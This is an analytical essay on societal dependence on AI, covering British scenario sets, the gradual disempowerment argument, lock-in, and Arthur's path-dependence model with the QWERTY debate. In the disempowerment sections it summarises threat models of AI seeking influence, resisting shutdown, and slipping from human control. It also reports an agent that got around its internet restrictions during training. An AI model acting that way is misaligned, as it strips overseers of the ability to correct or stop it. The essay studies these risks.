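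Energy supply is more prominent in the 2006 scenarios than in the 2026 ones. By 2040, small local grids supply over half of household electricity in the cities of Urban Colonies, and all of Tribal Trading follows from an energy shortage. In the 2026 scenarios, electricity matters mainly because AI uses it. In Augmented Growth, data centres need more electricity than the grid can deliver, and in Transformation Economy, high prices and planning rules hold back computing. In Open Frontier, hostile groups use AI to attack critical infrastructure, and in the years after Take-Off, the leading AI system might disrupt it. None of the 2026 narratives describes how engineers would run the grid if the AI stopped.

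The treatment of communications has changed in a similar way. In 2006, Curry and colleagues described what might happen to the networks themselves. In Tribal Trading, telephone exchanges are looted, and in Urban Colonies, a private network links successful cities while everyone else has to use an untrustworthy public internet. The 2026 narratives focus more on what the networks carry, such as fake videos and programs that persuade voters. Open Frontier includes service outages caused by runaway AI but doesn't describe how people would call an ambulance during one.

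### Relying on foreign suppliers

In the 2006 scenarios, fuel is the most important foreign supply. In Tribal Trading, Britain tries to secure oil and gas from Russia but loses out to Russia's customers in the east. In the 2023 scenarios, a few large technology companies are likely to dominate advanced AI for several years. By 2026, dependence on foreign AI has become a major theme.

In Open Frontier, Chinese systems are the usual choice outside the United States and Europe, and China uses other countries' dependence to gain political influence. Middle-sized powers become less dependent on America because they can also choose European or Chinese suppliers.

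Britain fares worse in Transformation Economy. Two American companies supply the systems most users rely on, and Britain also needs European cloud computing to run its AI. Access to the best systems sometimes depends on a country's political alignment, and Britain has little leverage in negotiations. The American government might nationalise the companies during the 2030s and restrict access. In Take-Off, it already controls access. Close allies get limited use of the best systems months after the American government does, and the public gets them months later still.

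These passages show a risk that formal control does not remove. A British hospital with an American system can switch it off at any time, but it can't make the supplier keep it running. Someone abroad might decide to withdraw the system, at a time the hospital doesn't choose.

In the Transformation Economy scenario, open-weight models are only about 18 months behind the leading ones, so they offer a partial fallback. A hospital that had already downloaded one could keep using it after an American company cut off access to its own models. The hospital would still need computers to run the model and staff who could adapt it to the hospital's work.

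No British service in the narratives goes through a cut-off like this. The Government Office for Science lists Britain's continued access to the models among the conditions needed for futures with high adoption. That is sensible for a story about rapid growth, but it means that the scenarios in which Britain relies most on foreign AI assume that the supply continues.

### How the scenarios answer the five questions

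The questions about Vermont's dispatch system also apply to each scenario. The answers for Knife's Edge refer to its summary and scores.

| Scenario | What do people depend on? | What fallback remains? | What does withdrawal cost, and how long does it take? | Who can decide it? | What would restore the earlier state? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perpetual Motion | Identity devices, guided vehicles | Paper maps, places beyond the network | Open | Individuals, briefly | Open |
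| Good Intentions | Carbon cards, traffic control | Buses, coaches, bicycles | Open | Government can delay the roll-out | Open |
| Urban Colonies | Separate local systems | Human drivers, local power | Open | Open | Drivers return after a failed trial |
| Tribal Trading | Cheap energy and complex systems, until they fail | Horses, bicycles, canals, local power | Mass hardship over two generations | Nobody; shortages force it | Nothing by 2055 |
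| Knife's Edge | Very capable general AI | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| Slow Burn | AI for routine digital work | Skilled people, who remain better at key tasks | Open | Open | Open |
| Open Frontier | Cheap AI from several countries | Other suppliers | Open | Open | Open |
| Augmented Growth | AI at work and in public services | People whose skills are fading | Open | Open | Open |
| Transformation Economy | Two American suppliers, European cloud computing | Open-weight models, 18 months behind | Open | American government might restrict access | Open |
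| Take-Off | AI that controls critical systems | Open | Open | People approve decisions in name only | Open |

All ten scenarios mention dependence, and most include some kind of fallback. Only Tribal Trading indicates what would be lost in a withdrawal or how long it would take, and it describes an unplanned collapse.

The gaps have a lot to do with the choice of uncertainties. The adoption score in the 2026 set covers how much people use AI and how much freedom they give it. Two countries could both score 5 even if one had practised staff ready to take over and the other had dismissed its own. Distinguishing the two countries would require a seventh uncertainty, about whether fallbacks survive.

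The 2026 set also leaves out a future in which fairly limited AI becomes essential to infrastructure. The Government Office for Science generally assumes that more capable systems will be more widely used, although it accepts that law, cost and culture could hold adoption back. Neither scenario with a capability score of 1 scores above 3 for adoption. Yet London's ambulance service came to depend on dispatch software that had none of the abilities described in these scenarios.

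### Testing policies without probabilities

Scenario-building is good at finding combinations that planners could easily miss if they studied trust, security and training separately. In Urban Colonies, public distrust could make a country's infrastructure more robust by keeping its systems apart. Augmented Growth combines excellent security with failing skills.

None of the sets gives probabilities, and the office put the likelihood of its 2026 scenarios outside the scope of the work. The scenarios also overlap, and the real future may mix several of them, so it would not make sense to divide 100% among the five. The fact that a policy works in four of the five scenarios therefore does not mean it has an 80% chance of success.

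Events also can't easily prove a scenario wrong. The timeline for Tribal Trading had oil reaching $200 a barrel in 2015, which did not happen, but Curry and colleagues had never predicted that it would. Counting this as an error would be unfair, but readers therefore can't judge the scenarios by their track record, as they could with a series of forecasts.

People who write scenarios reply that scenarios are meant to test policies. The Government Office for Science argues that under deep uncertainty even the range of outcomes is unknown, and that collecting more data or calculating probabilities cannot resolve this. Officials can still identify plans that would work in very different futures, or that would fail badly in one of them.

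The argument has some force. In a hypothetical case, a region could keep its manual dispatchers for £2 million a year. If a foreign supplier cut off its software, the region would lose £30 million without the dispatchers but only £5 million with them.

| | Supply continues | Supplier cuts off access |
|---|---|---|
| Region dismisses dispatchers | 0 | 30 |
| Region keeps dispatchers | 2 | 5 + 2 = 7 |

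Dismissing the dispatchers could leave the board worse off by 23, compared with only 2 for keeping them. A cautious board might therefore keep them without knowing how likely a cut-off was. To compare average costs, it would need that probability. The dispatchers save 25 in a year with a cut-off, so keeping them has the lower average cost if the yearly chance of one is above 2/25, or 8%.

Both methods require cost figures, however. If keeping the dispatchers cost 26 a year, the region would do better to dismiss them whether or not the supplier cut off access. The scenarios' purpose is therefore a better reason for leaving out probabilities than for leaving out switching costs and recovery times. Some of those figures are also easier to find than the probability of a distant future. London's ambulance service, for example, ran its paper system for one quiet night and learned how it coped.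 Engineers can also quantify some scenarios, such as simulated blackouts.

The office responds that it kept its scenarios broad so that each department could add the detail. The Department of Health and Social Care has added some. It took Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, assumed highly capable AI, and extended them further into the future. It then interviewed clinicians, regulators, people from the AI industry and others about how the health and care system might fare.

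The department changed the adoption question to ask whether using AI would build Britain's own capability or create "platform lock-in". It also asked whether Britain would build its AI or buy it. Those questions address effective control much more directly than the general adoption score does. The published account explains how the department adapted the scenarios, but does not say how much leaving a platform would cost or how long it would take a hospital to leave one.

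## The gradual disempowerment argument

The British scenarios describe societies that rely heavily on AI, but seldom explain why the people in them could not stop. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *Gradual Disempowerment*, arguing that humanity could permanently lose its influence over the economy, culture and the state through a long series of ordinary decisions to use AI. This could happen even if no AI system rebels and AI's abilities never improve suddenly.

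People depend on infrastructure for services such as electricity and ambulances, but institutions also need people to work, pay taxes and follow orders, which gives people bargaining power. When the hypothetical ambulance region retires its last dispatchers, it loses its fallback, and the dispatchers can no longer win better treatment by threatening to strike. Kulveit and colleagues write mostly about this loss of bargaining power.

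### Why institutions serve people

The argument starts from the premise that economies, states and cultures give people roughly what they want, partly because these systems cannot run without people. Kulveit and colleagues call this alignment, though they do not mean that institutions are just or satisfy everyone. People exert some influence deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting a company, but Kulveit and colleagues think people may exert even more simply by being needed.

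In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of gross domestic product (GDP), and workers' pay has stayed at around 60% of GDP for over a century. Consumers have money to spend mainly because someone pays them for their work.

Governments need taxpayers, administrators and soldiers. A government that mistreats the population its soldiers come from risks a mutiny, and individual officials can refuse an order. As evidence that this dependence protects citizens, Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, whose governments live largely on income such as oil revenue. These governments need less from their citizens and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. The comparison supports this claim but does not prove it. Norway earns a great deal from oil and is still a democracy, perhaps because its democratic institutions predate its oil income.

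Ideas have also depended on people to spread and act on them. A movement that ruined its followers usually weakened with them, which limited the harm it could do. If AI systems can write, spread and act on ideas, a harmful ideology might outlast the people it harms.

The next premise is that AI could remove these needs. Earlier machines took over particular tasks and left people to do the rest. A calculator does the sums, but someone has to decide which sums to do. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could eventually do both, across nearly all mental work. In a simplified model they include, wages rise at first and then collapse before machines have taken over every task. Rising wages would therefore be weak evidence that workers were secure.

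This premise requires far more capable AI than dependence does, as London's reliance on ordinary dispatch software showed.

### Why competition might reward delegation

Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that insist on close human oversight to fall behind those that let AI make decisions. An expert takes years to train, while a company can copy software for the price of the computers that run it. Employers also pay taxes on human labour and must follow safety and wage rules that have few equivalents for AI. States face similar pressure from their rivals.

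An owner still has selfish reasons to keep an alternative. A company that can change suppliers or go back to manual work can bargain for better prices and may survive a failure that ruins its competitors.

Which effect is stronger depends on how often automation fails and who pays for the failures. In a hypothetical case, two delivery companies start at the same size and reinvest their profits. One hands everything to AI and grows by 5% a year, while the other keeps staff who could take over and grows by 2%. The second company has 36% of their combined business after 20 years and 19% after 50.

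If the AI fails once every ten years and each failure costs the first company 30% of its business, the careful company grows faster, by 22% a decade (1.02¹⁰ = 1.22) compared with about 14% for the first company (1.05¹⁰ × 0.7 = 1.14). The two would grow equally fast if each failure cost the first company about 25%. But if its customers bear the loss, or the government bails it out, the first company will outgrow the careful one however bad the failures are.

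Owners may also be unable to keep an alternative on their own. Kulveit and colleagues describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which people and firms stop investing in a skill because they expect machines to take it over. A hospital might want to keep radiologists who can read scans unaided, but it cannot run a medical school by itself if students have stopped applying. The fallback can therefore start to disappear before the machine meant to replace it is ready. This connects the argument about bargaining power to the one about infrastructure, because the same decisions weaken workers and remove the fallback.

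### How losses could spread

Kulveit and colleagues argue that although people might use one institution to correct another, such as by voting for laws that restrain companies, companies can just as easily influence governments and voters. The tobacco industry, for instance, spent decades using its money to shape government policy and public attitudes. A company that profits from replacing people with AI would have a reason to lobby for rules that allow it, and growing profits to pay for the lobbying.

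Attempts to correct the problem can also move it elsewhere. If AI takes over most paid work, a government could tax the companies that run it and give everyone an income. People would then rely on the government's goodwill at a time when the government needed less from them. If the payments stopped, anyone who lived entirely on them would have nothing to fall back on, whereas a worker who loses her savings can still earn a wage.

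Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may live well but have less and less say in what happens, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to obtain necessities. For example, if people account for a shrinking share of spending, markets might stop maintaining the supply chains and services that people need to survive. This danger differs from being unable to switch a system off, because people want the service to continue and cannot make anyone provide it.

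| Premise | Dependence on infrastructure | Bargaining power |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions serve people partly because they need them | Not involved | Central |
| AI removes that need | Involved if the displaced staff were also the fallback | Central |
| Competition rewards those who delegate | Involved, because fallbacks decay | Central, because those who resist lose business or power |
| Losses in one area cause losses in others | Involved if people can no longer pay for essential services | Central |
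| The loss becomes effectively irreversible | Raises the cost of going back | Decides whether anyone can order it |

A country might have a government that responds to voters but no one who can dispatch an ambulance by hand. People might also lose influence over their government while still being able to run every service themselves.

### Earlier versions of the argument

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave an influential account in his essay *What failure looks like* (2019). In the first part, machine learning makes institutions better at improving whatever they can measure, such as the number of reported crimes, than at achieving what people want, such as safety. In the second part, AI systems that seek influence spread until society could not recover if many automated systems failed together. Christiano also imagined leaders discovering that, despite their nominal authority,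 they did not control their automated armies and bureaucracies.

Christiano attributed the problem largely to AI systems that had learned the wrong goals, but Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose influence even if every system did what its owner asked.

In October 2023, the British government published a discussion paper for its safety summit on the risks of advanced AI. According to the paper, one way people might lose control is by increasingly handing control of important decisions to AI.

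Neither account gives a probability for the outcome, though Kulveit and colleagues call the risk substantial. They quote Andrew Critch, who in 2024 estimated a 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AI in a way that led to human extinction, with most of that chance falling between 2030 and 2040.

### Whether people could take control back

Sienicki and Sienicki (October 2026) ask whether people could reverse their delegation in practice. In their definition, surviving humans are permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and will never again have a realistic way to restore it.

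They use separate quantities for the two conditions. One describes how much influence people have at a given time, from 0 for none to 1 for strong influence. The other is the probability that people will keep or regain their influence. A country under emergency rule might score low on the first and high on the second if its courts and opposition parties are likely to recover. There is no agreed way to measure either quantity, so for now they are more useful for distinguishing two claims than for calculation.

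The distinction also affects how people add up risks. Sienicki and Sienicki divide the total chance of a permanent disaster for humanity into two parts:

total risk = P(catastrophe) × P(permanent loss, given a catastrophe) + P(permanent loss without a catastrophe)

To use invented figures, if a sudden catastrophe has a 10% chance of happening and a 10% chance of being permanent if it does, it contributes 1% to the total risk. Adding a 3% chance of gradual disempowerment would bring the total to 4%, so an analysis of sudden disasters alone would miss three quarters of the risk.

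Sienicki and Sienicki also list six things that affect whether people can intervene. People need to find the source of the problem, observe what it does, have authority to act, and isolate the parts that matter. The other two are how far essential services depend on the system and whether an independent fallback exists. The ambulance region's board meets the first four conditions, since it knows where the software runs, can read its decisions, owns it and can switch it off. Its difficulty comes entirely from the last two. Extra copies of the software would not necessarily help, because they can keep a service going but also make a faulty process harder to stop.

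*The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs* (GideonF, 2025) examines how people could permanently lose power even if developers knew how to build powerful AI systems that shut down when asked. Some developers might still build systems that do not shut down. The post, which summarises an early draft, sketches eight routes, including laws that give AI a right not to be switched off and owners who hand over power because they have grown attached to their AI systems.

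The route to disempowerment most closely tied to infrastructure starts with the harm a shutdown would cause. People depend on automated organisations to stay alive, and the old backups can no longer meet the needs of a more complex society. Those who profit from this arrangement then lobby to preserve it. They may eventually defend it for its own sake, even when it has become much more harmful.

Competition is another route to loss of control, since an organisation that switches off its machines may lose to rivals that keep theirs running. The rivals could all agree to switch off, but GideonF compares their position to a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. For example, two countries might each get 3 if both switch off and 1 if neither does, while if only one switches off, it gets 0 and the other gets 5. Each country then does better by keeping its machines running, whatever the other does, so both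 end up with 1.

If the countries face the same choice every year, they may do better. Let δ be the value today of 1 received next year. Each country could promise to switch off as long as the other does, and to keep its machines running forever after a betrayal. Keeping the agreement is worthwhile if

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ 0.5.

Most governments value a benefit next year at far more than half of the same benefit this year, so the agreement could hold if each could monitor the other. The comparison with a one-shot game therefore fits best if the loser could not recover from a single betrayal. GideonF accepts that people are not permanently disempowered as long as cooperation remains possible.

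### From costly to permanent

The difficulty of leaving a system explains why people stay with it this year, but not why their descendants would still be stuck centuries later. If people had a 1% chance of escaping each year, they would have a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of still being stuck after 100 years and about a 5% chance after 300. For an even chance of still being stuck after 1,000 years, the yearly chance of escape would have to be about 0.07%. Anyone who predicts a loss of control lasting centuries has to explain what would keep that chance so low for so long.

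In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued that an institution run by artificial general intelligence (AI that can do the full range of human mental work) could preserve its aims by storing a detailed record of them, keeping many copies and repairing any that changed. This is hard for human institutions because leaders die and their successors have different aims. If most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an AI-run institution and gave it the means to defend itself, it might pursue the same aims for millions of years.

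The power of error correction is easy to underestimate. If each generation has a 1% chance of corrupting an institution's founding aims, the chance that they survive 500 generations is only 0.7%. Now let the institution keep three copies, with independent errors, and restore all three to the majority version in each generation. It loses its aims only if at least two copies go wrong together, which has a probability of

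3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003.

The chance of surviving 500 generations rises to 86%, and more copies would raise it further. The calculation leaves out errors that affect every copy and attacks from outside, so the institution would also need to be secure against rivals.

The philosopher William MacAskill uses a broader idea, persistent path dependence, in a 2025 essay. Path dependence is the influence of early, sometimes accidental, events on a process's outcome. MacAskill argues that events in the coming decades could have extremely long-lasting effects, even if nobody tries to fix a single plan for the future. AI-run institutions are one of his mechanisms, but he also considers leaders who never age and settlements in space that are easy to defend. His account covers more futures than that of Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman but makes a weaker claim about each, because something can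 have lasting influence without preventing further change.

Dependence on infrastructure alone does not provide such a mechanism. Britain could not have given up electricity at any point in the last several decades, yet in that time the government nationalised and later privatised the industry, and power companies moved from coal to gas and wind. Equipment also wears out, and each replacement is a chance to buy something different. If nobody can maintain the equipment, dependence ends in a breakdown like the one in Forster's story.

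Dependence could still protect an institution that preserved its aims by other means. If the AI-run institution in *AGI and Lock-in* also supplied food and power, people might not be able to survive a rebellion against it.

The loss of bargaining power comes closer to explaining why disempowerment would be permanent. People who have no money, whose labour nobody needs and who cannot revolt have few ways to make anyone rebuild a fallback. But Kulveit and colleagues do not show that this would last for centuries. Their mechanism also depends on continued competition, whereas the stable AI-run institution that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe requires serious competition to end. Competing AI-run companies and states might keep changing without people ever regaining control, but constant change makes it harder to predict that no opportunity to regain it would arise.

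### Objections and replies

The economist Tyler Cowen asked when humans were ever in control to begin with. Zvi quotes him in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* and accepts that no single group has ever been in charge, but argues that people's choices taken together have shaped most outcomes. He adds that when institutions failed people badly enough, people could eventually replace them.

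Cowen's question is worth asking about humanity's control over its whole future, which is hard to define and may never have existed. It is a weaker objection to claims about particular services, because an investigator can find out, for example, whether a hospital board could change its software in 2015 and whether it can now.

Cowen also expected checks and balances to continue, because AI systems in America and China would be unlikely to collude against humans. Zvi points out that the argument does not require collusion, only that each company or government hand over decisions to AI to keep up with its rivals, as in the prisoner's dilemma. This reply is sound, but it does not show that checks and balances would fail. Rivals sometimes preserve alternatives for their customers, as when two suppliers compete for the same hospital.

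David Manheim made a related objection in a discussion under GideonF's post. He thought the control people were supposed to lose was poorly defined. Even now, he wrote, a majority of citizens in a liberal democracy cannot reliably have a particular data centre shut down, because laws and procedures protect its owner. Companies already ignore laws and a few people already hold much of the power, and he thought AI had little to do with either.

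David Krueger, one of Kulveit's co-authors, said the objection fails for the last few years, and for earlier periods too if AI includes older technologies that help turn money into influence, such as algorithmic trading and marketing. Manheim replied that this had been a trend for a couple of decades at most, and Krueger roughly agreed. Krueger sees gradual disempowerment as a continuation of historical trends, but said that another co-author, David Duvenaud, would stress the change that comes when people are no longer needed. Krueger's view implies that researchers should already be able to find evidence of the process, while Duvenaud's implies that past trends may reveal little about what comes next.

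Vladimir Nesov, in the same discussion, asked which civilisation people were supposed to control. A person can run her own life without running the world, and a small country can govern itself without governing its neighbours. People might keep control of their own hospitals and power stations while AI directed most other activity. This would address many of the worries about infrastructure, provided those people had enough resources and nobody could take those resources away.

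*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* raises a more practical objection and suggests leaving much of the work until later. If the process is gradual, the essay argues, people will understand it better as it unfolds and will have powerful AI to help them respond. In the most extreme version, in which everyone loses out, everyone will also have a very strong reason to fix it.

Kulveit and colleagues answer that people may lose the means to act as their reasons for acting grow stronger. Workers who have lost their jobs, for example, have more reason to strike but no longer can. Zvi likes the idea of asking a trustworthy AI for a solution, but warns that people might take irreversible steps first. He also thinks a "gradual" process could last only a few years. Speed matters for infrastructure because a region that needs two years to train dispatchers can respond to a problem it notices three years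 ahead, but not to one it notices only a month ahead.

AI might also help people keep control. If every voter and shareholder had an AI adviser that faithfully served them, they could ask where current policies were leading and vote or invest accordingly. Kulveit and colleagues do not think this would be enough, because each system can follow its instructions while the overall result gets worse. For example, an adviser could correctly tell each hospital that it would save money by training fewer radiologists, even though the country would run short if they all did so. Still, Kulveit and colleagues propose developing AI delegates that represent people's interests, so they accept that advisers could do some good.

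Advisers could also warn the ambulance region's board that it was losing its fallback, and perhaps speed up the training of new dispatchers, but they could not replace the missing ones immediately.

Shareholders might also be protected by owning the companies that AI ran, but wealth does not guarantee lasting influence when new industries grow quickly. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which lost power to entrepreneurs during the Industrial Revolution despite starting from a strong position. But the aristocrats lost power to other people, so the example gives little support to the claim that humans in general would lose power to machines.

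Kulveit and colleagues are cautious about their own remedies. They suggest measuring how many important decisions AI makes, requiring human oversight of critical ones, and taxing income from AI to pay for human participation. They expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because companies have more reason to evade a rule the more money it costs them. Zvi doubts that human oversight would help much if the overseers could not understand the decisions and expected to lose their jobs for delaying them.

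### What the pauses of 2026 can show

AI developers stopped some of their work in August and September 2026. On 18 August, OpenAI announced it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. At the end of the month, Anthropic said it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some riskier training for several weeks. In September, after an agent got around its internet restrictions during training, OpenAI announced a wider pause covering its most capable models. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October.

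These decisions show that the suppliers still had effective control over at least part of their work, since they could stop it and withstand the consequences. This is weak evidence against the strongest version of the competition premise, in which competition prevents anyone from slowing down. The evidence is weak because the completed pauses lasted only weeks, and a company might accept a short delay but not a long one.

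The pauses are much weaker evidence about customers, because they mainly affected training, testing and an unreleased model. A hospital that had never used GPT-6.1 Astra lost no service when OpenAI held it back. A better test would be to withdraw a model that a hospital used every day and could not replace. Vermont's police did lose a system they used every day, but they still had older systems and paper.

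## Arthur's model of how a technology becomes locked in

Kulveit and colleagues expect competition and lost bargaining power to keep people delegating to AI, but a technology can become hard to leave without either. The economist W. Brian Arthur showed in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) that a market can settle on one technology because of the order in which people happened to adopt it, even if another would have served them better. This can happen under increasing returns, when each new user attracts more.

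Arthur had worked out most of the mathematics in an earlier paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983). It opens with the example of an island where cars are introduced all at once and drivers may use either side of the road. Once enough drivers happen to keep left, it is safer for everyone else to keep left too. Nobody could have predicted which side drivers would settle on, and it might not be the better one.

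### How each adopter chooses

Arthur considers two new technologies, A and B, that compete to replace an obsolete one. Each user keeps the old equipment until it wears out, then picks whichever new technology has the higher payoff at that moment and keeps it for good. Users come in two equally common types, one that prefers A and one that prefers B. The payoff from a technology is a fixed amount that reflects the user's preference, plus r for every earlier user who chose it.

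Suppose that A and B are ambulance dispatch systems. Rural regions prefer A because it works where the mobile signal is poor, and urban regions prefer B because it copes better with many calls at once. Each existing user adds 0.5 to a system's payoff, because the supplier has found more faults and more dispatchers already know how to use it. If n_A regions already use A and n_B use B, the payoffs are:

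| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Rural region | 10 + 0.5n_A | 6 + 0.5n_B |
| Urban region | 6 + 0.5n_A | 10 + 0.5n_B |

A rural region starts with a preference gap of 4 in favour of A. It will choose B if

6 + 0.5n_B ≥ 10 + 0.5n_A, which simplifies to n_B − n_A ≥ 4/0.5 = 8.

In general, the lead that changes a user's mind is the preference gap divided by r. (The calculation assumes that a region picks the more popular system if both are worth the same to it.)

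If 20 regions use B and 12 use A, for example, a rural region would get 16 from either system, so it follows the majority and chooses B. B's lead grows to 9, and the next rural region would get 16.5 from B and 16 from A. From then on, every region chooses B. If A gets 8 ahead instead, every later region chooses A.

### A random walk between two barriers

Until one system leads by 8, every rural region chooses A and every urban region chooses B, so the next choice depends on which region's old equipment wears out first. Arthur calls such details small events, meaning anything unknown to the person predicting the result. To that person, the lead is a random walk, going up or down by one with equal probability. A random walk between two fixed barriers is certain to reach one of them eventually, and the system that is ahead at that point wins every later customer.

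The average wait is easy to calculate. Let T(d) be the average number of further adopters needed when A leads by d. Each new adopter changes the lead to d + 1 or d − 1, so

T(d) = 1 + ½T(d + 1) + ½T(d − 1), with T(8) = T(−8) = 0.

The solution is T(d) = 64 − d², so lock-in takes 64 adopters on average when the systems start level. About half of such markets would lock in within 48 adopters, but about 18% would still not be locked in after 100.

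A's chance of winning is (8 + d)/16. If the first two regions to replace their equipment happen to be rural, this chance rises from 50% to 62.5%, even though neither system has changed.

Such accidents matter much less when one type of user is more common. If 52% of regions are rural, A wins about 66% of the time, and if 60% are rural, it wins about 96% of the time. Anyone who attributes a technology's success to luck therefore needs to show that early support was fairly evenly divided.

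### What changes without increasing returns

If other regions' choices make no difference (r = 0), rural regions always choose A and urban regions always choose B. There are no barriers, and the lead becomes small relative to the market. After 10,000 adopters, the lead would typically be about 100, giving the leading system 50.5% of the market.

With diminishing returns, a technology becomes less attractive as more people use it. Arthur's example is hydroelectric power, because builders use the best dam sites first. If r is −0.5, rural regions switch to B once A is more than 8 ahead. Both types then choose the less popular technology, which reduces the lead, and the market again ends up divided about equally.

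Increasing returns may also be too weak to cause lock-in. If the benefit from other users levelled off at 3, it could never outweigh a preference gap of 4, and customers would keep choosing both systems. So a popular system that improves with use is not necessarily locked in.

Where lock-in occurs, each new user makes it harder to undo. A rural region that chooses A gives up 6 when B leads by 20, and 46 when B leads by 100. A small subsidy could change the result early on but not later. Arthur adds that a subsidy large enough to revive the losing technology could drive out the winning one, so a government that wants to keep both has to set the subsidy very precisely.

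### When everyone chooses the worse technology

In the dispatch example, at least one type of region gets the system it prefers. Arthur's 1989 article also includes a case in which everyone could end up worse off. The economic historian Douglas Puffert, in *Path Dependence*, reproduces its payoffs, which are the same for all users:

| Previous adopters | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 50 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
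| Technology A | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 15 | 19 |
| Technology B | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 19 | 31 |

The first user chooses A, because its payoff is 10 and B's is 4. The second has slightly more reason to do the same, and nobody ever tries B. Each user makes a sensible choice, but their total payoff is lower than it would have been with B. If payoffs rise evenly between the columns, 100 users get 1,495 in total from A and would have got 1,885 from B.

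In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected that real people who knew these payoffs would prefer to wait while others went first. A company that owned B would also have good reason to subsidise its early users. On these figures, it could pay the first 20 users a total of 63 to bring each of them up to the 10 they would get from an untried A. The next 80 users would together get 948 more from B than from A, so the company could recover its money many times over by charging them for part of the difference.

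This is a good reply if someone owns the better technology and knows it will improve. Puffert points out that the cases economists cite usually involve poor foresight, so nobody knew which technology to subsidise.

For infrastructure, the calculation also leaves out a disadvantage of the subsidy. A supplier that pays early users to join expects to charge later users, who by then may have no good alternative. A region could get the better dispatch system and still lose effective control of it. Some suppliers have used the theory deliberately. The Santa Fe Institute's *W. Brian Arthur* quotes Eric Schmidt, formerly of Sun Microsystems, as saying that Sun launched the Java programming language on the basis of Arthur's ideas.

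An early lead can also be lost. Sony's Betamax video recorder had the American market almost to itself for two years, but the rival VHS format outsold it within months of arriving in 1977. Liebowitz and Margolis attribute this to VHS's longer recording time. Puffert agrees that recording time mattered, but cites evidence that manufacturers and shops then backed VHS partly because they saw others doing so.

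### The dispute over QWERTY

The best-known example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) traces it to Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer who spent years rearranging the keys of his typewriter to stop its metal typebars from jamming. Remington acquired the manufacturing rights in 1873. At the start of the 1880s, there were probably no more than about 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States, and some rival typewriters had no typebars to jam. One rival layout had a row of ten letters that could spell more than 70% of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of machines without typebars began to offer QWERTY as well.

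David gave three reasons for QWERTY's lock-in. The first was technical interrelatedness, which means that the parts of a system have to match. Touch typing, which spread from the late 1880s, began on Remington's keyboard, and a typist who had memorised that layout needed a machine that used it. The second was economies of scale. As more offices bought QWERTY machines, typists had more reason to learn QWERTY, which gave other offices more reason to buy the machines. The third was that investment in skills was almost irreversible. Manufacturers could change a keyboard cheaply, but typists could not easily learn a new layout, so manufacturers adopted the one typists already knew.

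David concluded that competition had led the industry to "the wrong system". He compared QWERTY with a layout August Dvorak patented in the 1930s, and cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which typists who switched to Dvorak's layout repaid the cost of retraining within ten days.

Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, answered that they had found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior. Their later article in Reason, *Typing Errors* (1996), describes a Navy experiment in which fourteen typists retrained on Dvorak keyboards for 83 hours and raised their average speed from 32 words a minute to 56, a gain of 75%. Eighteen others retrained on QWERTY and gained 28%. But the experimenters measured the Dvorak group's gain from the first test to the last, and the QWERTY group's from the average of the first four tests to the average of the last four. Averaging the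 early tests was enough to cut the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost half. Dvorak, who owned the patent on his keyboard, was the Navy's leading expert on such studies, and a professor who later tested keyboards himself reported that Dvorak had run the experiment.

Neil Kay (2011) reports in *Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY* that other studies found Dvorak to be 2.3%, 5% and 6.2% faster. Liebowitz and Margolis did not consider this a clear advantage. Kay replied that in a competitive market even a small advantage should be enough to win unless something prevents it.

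The two positions are compatible. Suppose that retraining takes 83 hours and a typist works at the keyboard for three hours a day. A 5% gain in speed would save her about 8.6 minutes a day, so she would make up the training time in about two and a half years. With a 2.3% gain, it would take more than five years. Few employers would pay for the retraining if she might leave. A beginner has nothing to unlearn, but has good reason to learn QWERTY because nearly every office uses it.

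Puffert observes that Liebowitz and Margolis never addressed David's account of how QWERTY became the standard. They argued that manufacturers could have taught people to type on other layouts, but gave no evidence that any did so at the time. There is therefore fairly good evidence that history helped determine the layout, but only weak evidence that people have lost much as a result.

### Three degrees of path dependence

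Much of the argument was about what counts as a mistake. Liebowitz and Margolis divided path dependence into three degrees:

- First-degree: an early choice has lasting effects but does no harm. A region might pick one of two equally good dispatch systems and keep it for decades.
- Second-degree: the choice turns out badly, but nobody could have known that at the time. The region's supplier might unexpectedly go bankrupt, for example.
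- Third-degree: a better choice was available, people knew or could have found out that it was worth the cost, and they still did not make it.

Only a third-degree error is remediable. A first-degree case involves no error. In a second-degree case, people could have avoided the error only with knowledge they didn't have, and correcting it now would cost more than it would gain. The definition of a third-degree error also covers missed opportunities, so a board that ignored good advice in 2015 made a third-degree error even if correcting it is not worthwhile in 2026.

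Liebowitz and Margolis doubted that such errors were common, because anyone who knew about one could usually profit by correcting it. They also counted the cost of getting everyone to agree as a real cost, like the cost of new equipment. This is reasonable, but it makes almost any arrangement that survives look efficient, even one that works badly.

Britain's coal wagons are an example of this difficulty. In the mid-twentieth century, the railways were still hauling small, antiquated wagons. Puffert cites the historian Peter Scott's estimate that larger modern wagons under the railways' control would have cut their operating costs by about 56% and earned society a return of about 24%. Scott also found that few customers benefited from small deliveries, which another historian had cited in defence of the small wagons.

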